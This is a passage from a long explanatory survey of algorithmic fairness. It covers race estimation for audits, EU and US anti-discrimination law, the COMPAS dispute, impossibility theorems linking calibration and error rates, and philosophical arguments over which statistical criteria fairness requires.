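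They also tested this on about 9,000 applications to a US master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Other features predicted gender only weakly (AUC 0.59). The constrained model rejected 43 people whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose applications resembled those of men. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Separate thresholds made the rates almost equal, with a further loss of accuracy of less than 1%.

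*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model favours fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who applied to study machine learning would be at a disadvantage because few women had done so before her.

The proof assumes that the bank knows everyone's true probability of repaying, and it doesn't cover equal opportunity. It also doesn't address the objection that separate thresholds are wrong in principle, however accurate the policy is overall.

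### Estimating who belongs to which group

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, explain that lenders seldom know applicants' race because US rules generally bar them from collecting it, except for mortgages. The usual method of estimating it from surname and address is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. For a person with surname $n$ who lives in place $g$, the probability of belonging to group $s$ is

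$$P(s \mid n, g) = \frac{P(s \mid n)\,P(g \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid n)\,P(g \mid s')}.$$

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B and the other 40% belong to group A. Suppose also that 80% of B and 20% of A live south of the river. If a person with that surname lives south of the river, the probability that they belong to B is 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), or about 86%. The formula assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, which is false when relatives with the same name live near one another.

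*STRATA* (2025) gives the method's error rate on Florida voter records as 15.1%. Xin and colleagues applied a version that also uses first names to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had stated their race. It labelled 81% of them correctly but labelled nearly a third of the Black voters as white.

These errors can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one contains 70 members of A and 30 of B, and the poor one contains 30 of A and 70 of B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure 100% for A and 0% for B.

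In the lending example, an auditor who knew only which side of the river people live on would see approval rates of 45% in the north and 30% in the south. The table compares three ways of estimating the gap between A and B, in percentage points:

| Method | Lending example | Chen and colleagues' lender |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 25 | 40 |
| Assign each person to the likelier group | 15 | 100 |
| Count each person partly in each group, by probability | 9 | 40 |
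| Solve for the groups' rates | 25 | 250 |

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) gives the last method, which finds approval rates $a$ and $b$ that would produce the observed figures. Here, $0.8a + 0.2b = 45$ in the north and $0.2a + 0.8b = 30$ in the south, so $a = 50$ and $b = 25$. This is correct if address makes no difference to approval within each group. For Chen and colleagues' lender, approval depends only on address, and the method gives an impossible gap of 250 points. Counting people by probability works when neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group.

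An auditor who sees only names and addresses can't tell which assumption holds. According to Xin and colleagues, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that such data generally determine only a range of possible disparities. In the lending example, the gap could be anywhere from 55 points in A's favour to 25 points in B's favour.

In real audits too, estimating race can make a gap look smaller or larger. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans in which the racial gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points when researchers counted applicants by their probability of belonging to each racial group, but 2.3 points when they estimated race from photographs. Xin and colleagues found that Black voters in North Carolina paid $2.66 a month more for car insurance than white voters using stated race, but $3.42 more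 using estimated race. For Asian voters, using estimated race reduced the gap from $2.04 to $1.77. Chen and colleagues note that regulators used such estimates to support a $98 million fine against a car lender.

### Sensitive data in Europe

In the EU, estimating ethnicity raises a legal problem as well as a statistical one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data "revealing" ethnic origin, religion, health and certain other characteristics unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so audits by sex or age are easier to justify.

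Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that the prohibition on processing sensitive data extends to surnames and postcodes when an auditor uses them to infer ethnicity. The EU's Court of Justice has held that data count as sensitive if they can reveal a protected characteristic even indirectly. Some scholars fear that this will make almost all data sensitive, and would count data as sensitive only if someone intends to infer a protected characteristic from them or can do so reliably. The intention test wouldn't help the auditor, who is trying to infer ethnicity, but the reliability test might, because inaccurate estimates weaken the case for treating a surname as sensitive. The estimates themselves are sensitive data even when they are wrong, since data protection law also covers false information about people.

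The auditor therefore needs an exception. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data when this is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. It doesn't specify a method. Papageorgiou judges necessity by asking whether estimation or using people's real data is less intrusive, more effective and more reasonable. Either could be preferable. Estimation spares people a question about their ethnicity, but it assigns them an ethnicity without asking, and its errors make the audit less useful. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception beyond high-risk systems.

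Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act limits which data developers can use to impose fairness constraints, but it doesn't prohibit any proxy. Other parts of Article 10 require developers to check their data for bias and take steps against it, but don't name a fairness criterion. The main limits on proxies come from the law on direct and indirect discrimination, including the "inextricable link" test that Weerts and colleagues describe.

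The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026). The committee calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. These are recommendations to the government, so they don't yet restrict the use of proxies or fairness constraints, but existing discrimination law still applies to both.

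### The United States after the retreat from disparate impact

Under US law, a company that finds a gap between groups and ignores it risks a claim of disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others and has no legitimate justification. The law on disparate impact also covers accidental proxies, and it gives companies a reason to adopt fairness constraints. But some of these constraints, such as separate thresholds for each group, risk a claim of disparate treatment, which also includes the deliberate use of a proxy.

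Swisher argues in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* that neither doctrine suits proxies a model learns for itself. A model has no intentions, and when a disparity arises from a hundred features together, a claimant can't easily identify the practice that caused it. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after employers using its screening tool rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, and his claims of disparate impact were still pending when Swisher wrote in 2026.

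Swisher proposes presuming discrimination whenever the mutual information between a model's classifications and a protected attribute exceeds a set limit. For yes-or-no decisions, this rule would nearly require demographic parity, because mutual information is zero only when approval rates are equal. The rule could also miss the complete exclusion of a very small group.

Since 2025, the federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact liability. An executive order that April made it federal policy to eliminate this liability as far as possible. In December, the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, as the law firm Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement* reports. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry (2026), *FTC,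 like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The most important change for lenders is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under this rule, in force since 21 July, the main federal law against credit discrimination no longer covers disparate impact. The agency argues that the statute has no wording about effects and that earlier regulators relied only on its legislative history. That history does support disparate impact claims, since a 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for this statute. It has recognised disparate impact in employment and housing law, so mortgage lenders can still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

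The rule loosens the constraint on accidental proxies. A lender whose zip code model turns away a disproportionate number of Black borrowers no longer violates this regulation unless the lender meant to discriminate. But the rule also places stricter limits on using group membership to help people. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders that run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

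Attorney General Bondi's July 2025 memorandum, guidance for organisations that receive federal funds, mainly constrains proxies. It covers only proxies that an institution chooses on purpose, so it doesn't cover a zip code that a model uses only because it predicts repayment. It could also affect fairness constraints. A hiring model that rewards long hair so that more women are hired uses a neutral trait as a substitute for sex, which is close to what the memorandum condemns. Separate thresholds for each group use the attribute openly, so ordinary disparate treatment law applies to them instead.

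Courts may overturn the CFPB's rule. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that they, not the agency, have the final say on what the statute means. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October. Another lawsuit, in the District of Columbia, seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

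Many states still recognise disparate impact, so accidental proxies can be unlawful there whatever happens to the federal rule. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites New Jersey, which recently adopted detailed rules on disparate impact. For insurers that use AI and outside consumer data, Xin and colleagues point to New York's guidance and a draft testing framework in Colorado. Both constrain proxies by having insurers test their models for unfair discrimination, and both allow them to use estimates of race when actual data are missing. Neither requires a particular fairness constraint.

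## Why the criteria conflict

In the lending example, a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups, yet reliable borrowers in group B get loans less often than equally reliable borrowers in group A. The same combination caused the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

### The COMPAS dispute

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters at the news site ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, and searched criminal records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or above as higher risk. A "positive" here is someone who reoffends.

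| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Positive predictive value: share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica and its critics both had their facts right. ProPublica based its accusation on the false positive and false negative rates. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Other critics showed that people with the same score reoffended about equally often regardless of race.

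The denominator of a false positive rate is the number of people who did not reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead divides by the number predicted to reoffend, which would give 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white ones, slightly reversing the disparity ProPublica reported.

Northpointe's defence held for race but not for sex. Among people with scores of 8 or above, 61.2% of men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica had assembled the data behind the evidence on race. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It affects the predictive values but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates.

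### An identity that links the rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's accusation are connected by arithmetic. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. In the lending example, the bank approves $\text{TPR}\cdot pN$ people who repay and $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)N$ who default, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Among approved applicants, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

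$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

The product is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and (0.35/0.65) × 0.25 × 0.571 = 7.7% in group B. Both match the bank's actual false positive rates.

If two groups have the same positive predictive value but different base rates, their ratios of false positive rate to true positive rate must differ. The bank could lower A's false positive rate to B's 7.7% and keep the predictive value at 80%, but A's true positive rate would then fall to 31%, compared with 57% for B.

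COMPAS was in the same position, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Across all defendants, 63% of those who reoffended had been rated higher-risk, and 61% of those rated higher-risk reoffended. If both figures had held exactly in each group, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cut-off she examined, including the one ProPublica used.

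She also showed how such a gap can lengthen sentences. If a court added two years to the sentence of everyone rated higher risk, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than white defendants who would not reoffend, because the false positive rate is 21 percentage points higher for Black defendants.

The identity has one exception. If the bank approved half of the repayers in each group and none of the defaulters, the predictive value would be 100%, the false positive rate zero and the true positive rate 50% in both groups. But the groups would still differ in how many of the people refused would have repaid, at 33% in A and 21% in B.

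### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

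All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect. To see why, let $y$ be the average score of people who repay and $x$ the average score of people who default. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, this equation can hold for both groups only when $1-y = 0$. Then everyone who repays has a score of 1, and everyone who defaults has a score of 0.

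In the lending example, repayers have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B, and defaulters average 0.32 and 0.25. Because the scores are calibrated, the groups can't match on both averages here. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk without a computer.

Researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s. Smola and Smola give short proofs that any two of independence, separation and sufficiency exclude each other when base rates differ, apart from degenerate cases:

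| Pair | What can satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Independence and separation | only scores that carry no information about the outcome |
| Separation and sufficiency | only scores that reveal the outcome with certainty |
| Independence and sufficiency | nothing |

The first result follows from the argument about repayers and defaulters in the section on removing proxies. To prove the second, we replace each score with the share of people who repay at that score. Sufficiency makes that share the same in both groups, so the new score is calibrated and the proof above applies. For the third, if both groups have the same mix of scores and repay equally often at each score, they must repay equally often overall, which contradicts the assumption that their base rates differ.

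### How much the theorems forbid

The theorems don't show that fairness is impossible unless fairness requires all of these criteria. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, object that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". Even someone who wants every criterion still has several options under the theorems.

One option is to accept near misses. Write $G_1$ for the amount by which repayers' average score in A exceeds that in B, and $G_0$ for the same difference among defaulters. For calibrated scores, the averages above give

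$$p_A G_1 + (1-p_A)\,G_0 = (p_A - p_B)\bigl(1 - (y_B - x_B)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the difference in base rates multiplied by how far the score falls short of perfect prediction in group B. In the lending example, it is 15 × 0.70, or about 10.5 percentage points. If the base rates differed by 2 points and the score were equally informative, the weighted average of the two gaps would be 1.4 points, which many people would tolerate.

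There is some evidence that models can come close to meeting the conflicting criteria in practice. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) describes a study by Bell and colleagues that found many such models across 18 real datasets. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that as the tolerance shrinks to zero, either the prediction must approach perfection or the base rates must approach equality. The two findings are compatible, but the number of acceptable models depends on the chosen tolerance. Dai and Xiao want developers to keep measuring conflicting criteria and to set tolerances for them, because different people mean different things by fairness.

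Another option is to keep calibration and equalise only one kind of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that this is possible but no better than randomising some of an existing model's predictions. In the lending example, the bank could equalise repayers' average scores by replacing the scores of a random 76% of group A with 0.5, the group's base rate. The scores would stay calibrated, but the gap between defaulters' average scores would grow from 7 to 21 points.

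### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, get round the conflict by requiring calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions. Take the lottery from the section on building criteria into a model, which gave both groups a true positive rate of 60.6% and a false positive rate of 15.2%. The bank can give each applicant a new score equal to the repayment rate among people in the same group who got the same decision:

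| Group | Decision | New score |
|---|---|---|
| A | approve | 0.80 |
| A | refuse | 0.32 |
| B | approve | 0.68 |
| B | refuse | 0.20 |

These scores are calibrated within each group, and applying a threshold of 0.5 to everyone reproduces the lottery's decisions. The method works whenever, in each group, the share of approved people who repay is at least the threshold and the share of refused people who would repay is below it. In this example, if the bank's threshold is above 0.68, the only rule that meets these conditions is to refuse everyone. More informative data make the conditions easier to meet.

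Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method removes the differences in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated, so calibration alone didn't force the disparity that ProPublica found. But the positive predictive values must still differ, and in the lending example they are 80% and 68%. The new scores also contain less information than the old ones. About 97 people in A who would repay have moved from a score of 0.80 to 0.32, and a lender who could still see the old scores would want to approve them. Nobody in A shares a score with anyone in B, so people can no longer rely on calibration to ensure that an equal score means equal treatment.

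### A weaker form of calibration

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, replace calibration with a weaker criterion called Spanning. It requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group. If 25% of a group reoffend but everyone in it has a score above 0.25, the scores overstate the group's risk and violate Spanning.

Spanning is compatible with equalized odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. In one of their examples, two of three people in the first group have the outcome and two of four in the second. The model gives a score of 1 to one of the two people with the outcome in each group and 0 to everyone else. Both groups have a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of zero, and both base rates lie between 0 and 1.

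Spanning is easy to meet, since giving one person in each group a 0 and another a 1 is enough. Nielsen and Stewart reply that they propose it only as one requirement among others, and that nobody can guarantee both Spanning and equalized odds this way without knowing people's outcomes in advance. That is true of an exact guarantee, but if the bank tossed a coin to give each of its 2,000 applicants a score of 0.8 or 0.2, the scores would satisfy Spanning and come very close to equalized odds while being useless. Spanning also doesn't require a score to mean the same thing in every group, which was the point of Northpointe's defence.

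### When people respond to the rule

All these results take the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, assume instead that people choose how to behave, knowing how an institution will classify them. Someone who complies with a requirement raises their chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. If the decision is worth $r$ to them and complying costs $c$, they comply when

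$$c \le r\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

Suppose loan applicants can make themselves reliable before they apply, for example by building up savings. Under the bank's lottery, reliable applicants are about 45 percentage points more likely to get a loan than unreliable ones. If a loan is worth $2,200, becoming reliable is worthwhile for anyone who can do it for less than $1,000. Suppose half of group A can, but only 35% of group B, while half of B can do it for less than $1,400. If the bank offers B better terms that make a loan worth $3,080, half of B will become reliable too. The groups will then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so the positive predictive value will be 80% in both and the criteria will no longer conflict.

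The drawback is that the same decision now brings different benefits to different groups. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable when one group's costs are uniformly higher. If the share of people with costs below some positive amount is the same in both groups, the bank can achieve equal base rates with the same terms for everyone. In other cases, equal terms may equalize base rates only by discouraging people who would have complied anyway.

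The result applies only to behaviour that people can still change. Penn and Patty think it suits tax compliance and eligibility for benefits, but not medical diagnoses or past crimes. A hospital can't make two groups equally likely to have a disease by changing how much they gain or lose from a diagnosis.

### Why no finite checklist certifies fairness

The three criteria do not conflict when the two groups have equal base rates. But Smola and Smola proved in May 2026 that no finite list of criteria can rule out every difference between two groups, and this holds even when base rates are equal.

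Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, repay their loans, and the bank records applicants' incomes as low, middle or high. In A, 25% have low incomes, 50% middle and 25% high. In B, half have low incomes and half high. If these levels are scored 0, 1 and 2, the average is 1 in both groups, so a criterion that compares averages would show no difference. Yet a bank that lent only to people with middle incomes would approve half of A and nobody in B.

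The proof treats the difference between the groups as a vector, here (−25, 50, −25), and each criterion as another vector, here (0, 1, 2). A criterion is satisfied when its vector and the difference are at right angles, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. If every criterion on a list is at right angles to the difference, the difference is itself a criterion that the list missed.

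With only three income levels, a short list of criteria can be complete, because equal shares at two levels guarantee an equal share at the third. The theorem matters when features can take infinitely many values, but even then a few criteria may account for most of the difference. In Smola and Smola's test on the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria, but those two were chosen by a calculation on the data and aren't familiar fairness measures.

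Smola and Smola count any difference between the groups' data as unfairness, which is too broad because it doesn't depend on what the model decides. A bank that lent to everyone on the same terms would still violate some criterion if A and B had different incomes. Smola and Smola therefore say that unfairness originates in the data and not in the algorithm, but a difference in incomes doesn't show that the bank treated anyone unfairly.

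The notion is also too narrow, because identical data don't guarantee fairness. If members of B repaid more often than members of A, but a prejudiced clerk wrongly recorded some of B's payments as missed, the two groups' records could look the same, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the problem. Smola and Smola also acknowledge that individual and causal definitions of fairness fall outside their framework. They recommend choosing criteria to suit the setting, such as equal error rates in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

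## Which statistical criteria fairness requires

The conflict between the criteria is a problem for fairness only if fairness requires all of them. A criterion is necessary for fairness if every system that violates it is unfair. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven criteria and argues that ten are not necessary and that the other, calibration within groups, might be. Hedden is concerned with whether predictions are unfair to people because of the group they belong to, not with how the predictions are then used.

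### Coins in two rooms

In Hedden's example, each person is randomly assigned a biased coin and then one of two rooms. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room 1 has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125. Room 2 has ten people with coins labelled 0.6 and ten with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels say, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

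| Quantity that a criterion requires to be equal | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of "heads" predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
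| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor violates all ten criteria in the table.
4. So none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

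The first premise only defines "necessary", and the third is arithmetic. A random draw would divide these 40 coins exactly this way about once in 138 billion tries, but Hedden needs only one possible case. The rooms differ because Room 1 has mostly clear cases and Room 2 has only close ones.

Hedden supports the second premise by pointing out that the predictor uses only the label, which is plainly the relevant feature and not a proxy for the room. No other predictor could be expected to do as well. Giving people prizes or penalties according to the predictions about them would not make the predictor unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

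The predictor can't violate calibration, because the labels are the true chances. That doesn't show that fairness requires calibration, so Hedden argues for this separately. If a score of 0.7 were stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another, anyone relying on it would have to treat the two groups differently.

Calibration can conflict with keeping group membership out of a model. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in Room 1 has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in Room 2 has one with a 30% chance. Only a predictor that uses the room is calibrated. If the two requirements conflict, Hedden would give up the requirement that the model ignore group membership.

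### Whether people are like coins

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) accepts the example but denies that it applies to most real systems. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A bank can't watch one applicant repay the same loan a thousand times, so it looks at a thousand similar people and assigns the applicant their average repayment rate.

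They argue that judging someone by what other people did fails to treat that person as an individual, and so is wrong without a good enough reason. Preventing serious harm could be such a reason, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes is shared proportionately between groups. Equalized odds might be the right test of whether it is. The coin predictor's predictions never depend on other people's conduct, so its fairness doesn't show that real systems can be fair without satisfying equalized odds.

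This allows for a necessary criterion but does not identify one. Philosophers also dispute the moral premise. Frederick Schauer doubts that there is a clear line between individual and statistical evidence, because using a person's own record also relies on generalisations. Viganò and colleagues reply that generalising from a driver's own past still differs from generalising from other drivers.

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher tries to repair the example by imagining a factory that makes coins in batches. Coins in the same batch have the same bias, and each coin's label comes from tossing other coins in its batch. The predictor still seems fair, although it now relies on data about other coins. But Viganò and colleagues think the distinction between data about the case itself and data about other cases matters morally only for people.

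Hedden's own paper contains a better answer, which applies to any calibrated model of real behaviour, such as the bank's model of repayment. If the bank randomly assigns applicants to two rooms, the model's error rates may differ between the rooms. But the model was trained on other people, and it doesn't treat any applicant unfairly because of their room.

This version shows that the ten criteria aren't necessary for every way of grouping people, but it leaves open whether some are necessary for race or sex. Hedden acknowledges that a person's room has no influence on their credit history, whereas race may have a great deal. A defender of equalized odds can require it only for groups with a history of disadvantage, and the coin argument doesn't refute that narrower requirement.

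The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equalized odds by changing which people it compares. The usual version classifies people by what happened, so someone whose 0.75 coin lands tails counts as a false positive. Grant classifies them by whether they were qualified at the time of the decision. If being qualified means having a coin that favours heads, the predictor classifies all 40 people correctly. Both rooms then have error rates of zero, so the example is no longer a counterexample to equalized odds.

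The revised criterion is harder to apply to the bank. If the bank's scores are people's true chances of repaying, and anyone more likely than not to repay is creditworthy, the bank makes no mistakes either. But a score of 0.2 may be an average over people with very different chances, in which case the bank is turning away some creditworthy members of B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Grant, this could happen because disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so the reliable ones have trouble showing that they are reliable. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. An auditor can't check the revised criterion against the bank's records, because nobody can observe a person's true chance of repaying.

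### Whether calibration survives

Defenders of calibration often say it makes a score "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 from a model calibrated by race and age but not sex.

| People with a score of 8 | Share with the outcome |
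|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these figures is Emily's risk. Choosing the right group for a person is what probability theorists call the reference class problem. If we could solve it, we could look up each person's risk and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score. Otherwise, calibration by race doesn't guarantee that Emily's 8 means the same as a Black man's. Multicalibration covers more groups, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

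Hu rejects this argument for calibration and leaves open whether there are others. One possible argument, which *On Fairness and Calibration* raises about race, is that an uncalibrated score gives people an incentive to interpret it differently for different groups. Among people with a score of 8 in Hu's example, 92.5% of men have the outcome but only 67.5% of women, so a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same score differently by sex. Developers can remove that incentive by calibrating the score for the groups a judge is likely to notice. This makes calibration useful, but it doesn't show that every uncalibrated score is unfair.

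Fleisher describes a case in which an uncalibrated score seems fair. A city is deciding which houses to clear of lead paint, which is more common in the homes of Black owners. Missing a house could poison a child, and the work is comparatively cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A 10 then corresponds to a higher risk for Black owners than for white ones, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. Hedden could reply that calibration applies only to predictions, and that this 10 is a recommendation. Fleisher thinks the two can't be separated, because whether a system is unfair depends on how people use it.

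*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* sets out a related puzzle. A lack of calibration seems to make sentencing unfairly biased but doesn't seem to make an ordinary job market unfairly biased, and no difference between the two seems to explain this. The paper favours revising views about algorithms to match views about ordinary hiring.

### Rival accounts of what fairness requires

Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker requirement than calibration, called base rate tracking. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, define it in terms of each group's average score $\bar{R}$ and base rate $p$:

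$$\bar{R}_A - p_A = \bar{R}_B - p_B.$$

Average scores may differ between groups by no more than the groups' base rates do. The bank's scores meet this requirement, as all calibrated scores do, because each group's average score equals its base rate. If the bank relabelled its scores as 0.9 and 0.1, the group averages would be 0.50 and 0.30. These scores would still satisfy sufficiency, even though they turn a 15-point difference in repayment rates into a 20-point difference in average scores.

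Because base rate tracking uses averages, errors within a group can cancel out. In one of Eva's examples, a car insurer rates drivers with good credit at 5% risk and those with bad credit at 10%. Among old drivers, the actual risks are 2.5% and 5%. Among young drivers, the risk is 3.75% regardless of credit. Both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%, so Eva concludes that the scores are fair to both. Hu replies that they are unfair to young drivers, because the insurer sorts them by credit, which does not predict their risk.

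The requirement can also be violated without making anyone worse off. Fleisher reports a counterexample from Grant in which a lender overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only those whose risk is so low that they all get loans anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that fairness sometimes means ignoring differences in risk, as when airport security screens every passenger's bags. Like calibration, base rate tracking conflicts with equalized odds.

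Other accounts focus on how decision-makers weigh different mistakes. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hellman connects equal predictive accuracy with what we should believe about a person, and error rates with what we should do. If a court accepts more wrongful detentions for each missed reoffender among Black defendants than among white ones, it may be giving less weight to Black defendants' liberty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

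The lending example shows how misleading that evidence can be. In group A, the bank makes 100 bad loans and turns away 100 people who would have repaid, a ratio of 1 to 1. In group B, it makes 50 bad loans and turns away 150 people who would have repaid, a ratio of 1 to 3. The bank uses the same threshold for everyone, and the ratios differ because more members of B have low scores. Judging by the ratios alone, the bank would seem much more concerned about avoiding bad loans in B.

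To reach a ratio of 1 to 1 in B, the bank would have to lend to 100 of B's low scorers, of whom 80 would default. It would then accept risks in B that it refuses in A, so it would hardly be weighing mistakes equally. Hellman treats unequal ratios as only suggestive of unfairness because they depend on base rates. Hedden's rooms example shows that the ratios can differ even when base rates are equal.

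According to the Encyclopedia, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for advantaged groups. The coin example is not a counterexample to this account, because nobody could improve the predictions in Room 2.

For the bank, the answer depends on facts that aren't in the table, such as whether records of rent payments would identify reliable borrowers among B's low scorers. It also depends on the measure of accuracy, because the bank classifies the same share of each group correctly but its AUC is lower in B. Someone with Hedden's view of fairness could object that a group's history can't make a prediction unfair, though that history may give the bank a strong reason to improve the prediction.

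Robert Long argues against requiring equal false positive rates. People whom a system wrongly flags can complain about the mistake, but Long denies that their group's higher error rate shows that they faced a greater risk because of their group. The same reasoning applies to the bank, which refuses reliable borrowers more often in B but would refuse anyone with the same score, whatever their group. Long thinks fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of mistakes in each group. If a mistake harms members of one group more, the decision-maker should set a different threshold for them.

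Grant's evidentiary unfairness is a problem for this argument. If reliable members of B have low scores because of disadvantage, treating equal scores equally does little to address the unfairness to them.

### Criteria as evidence

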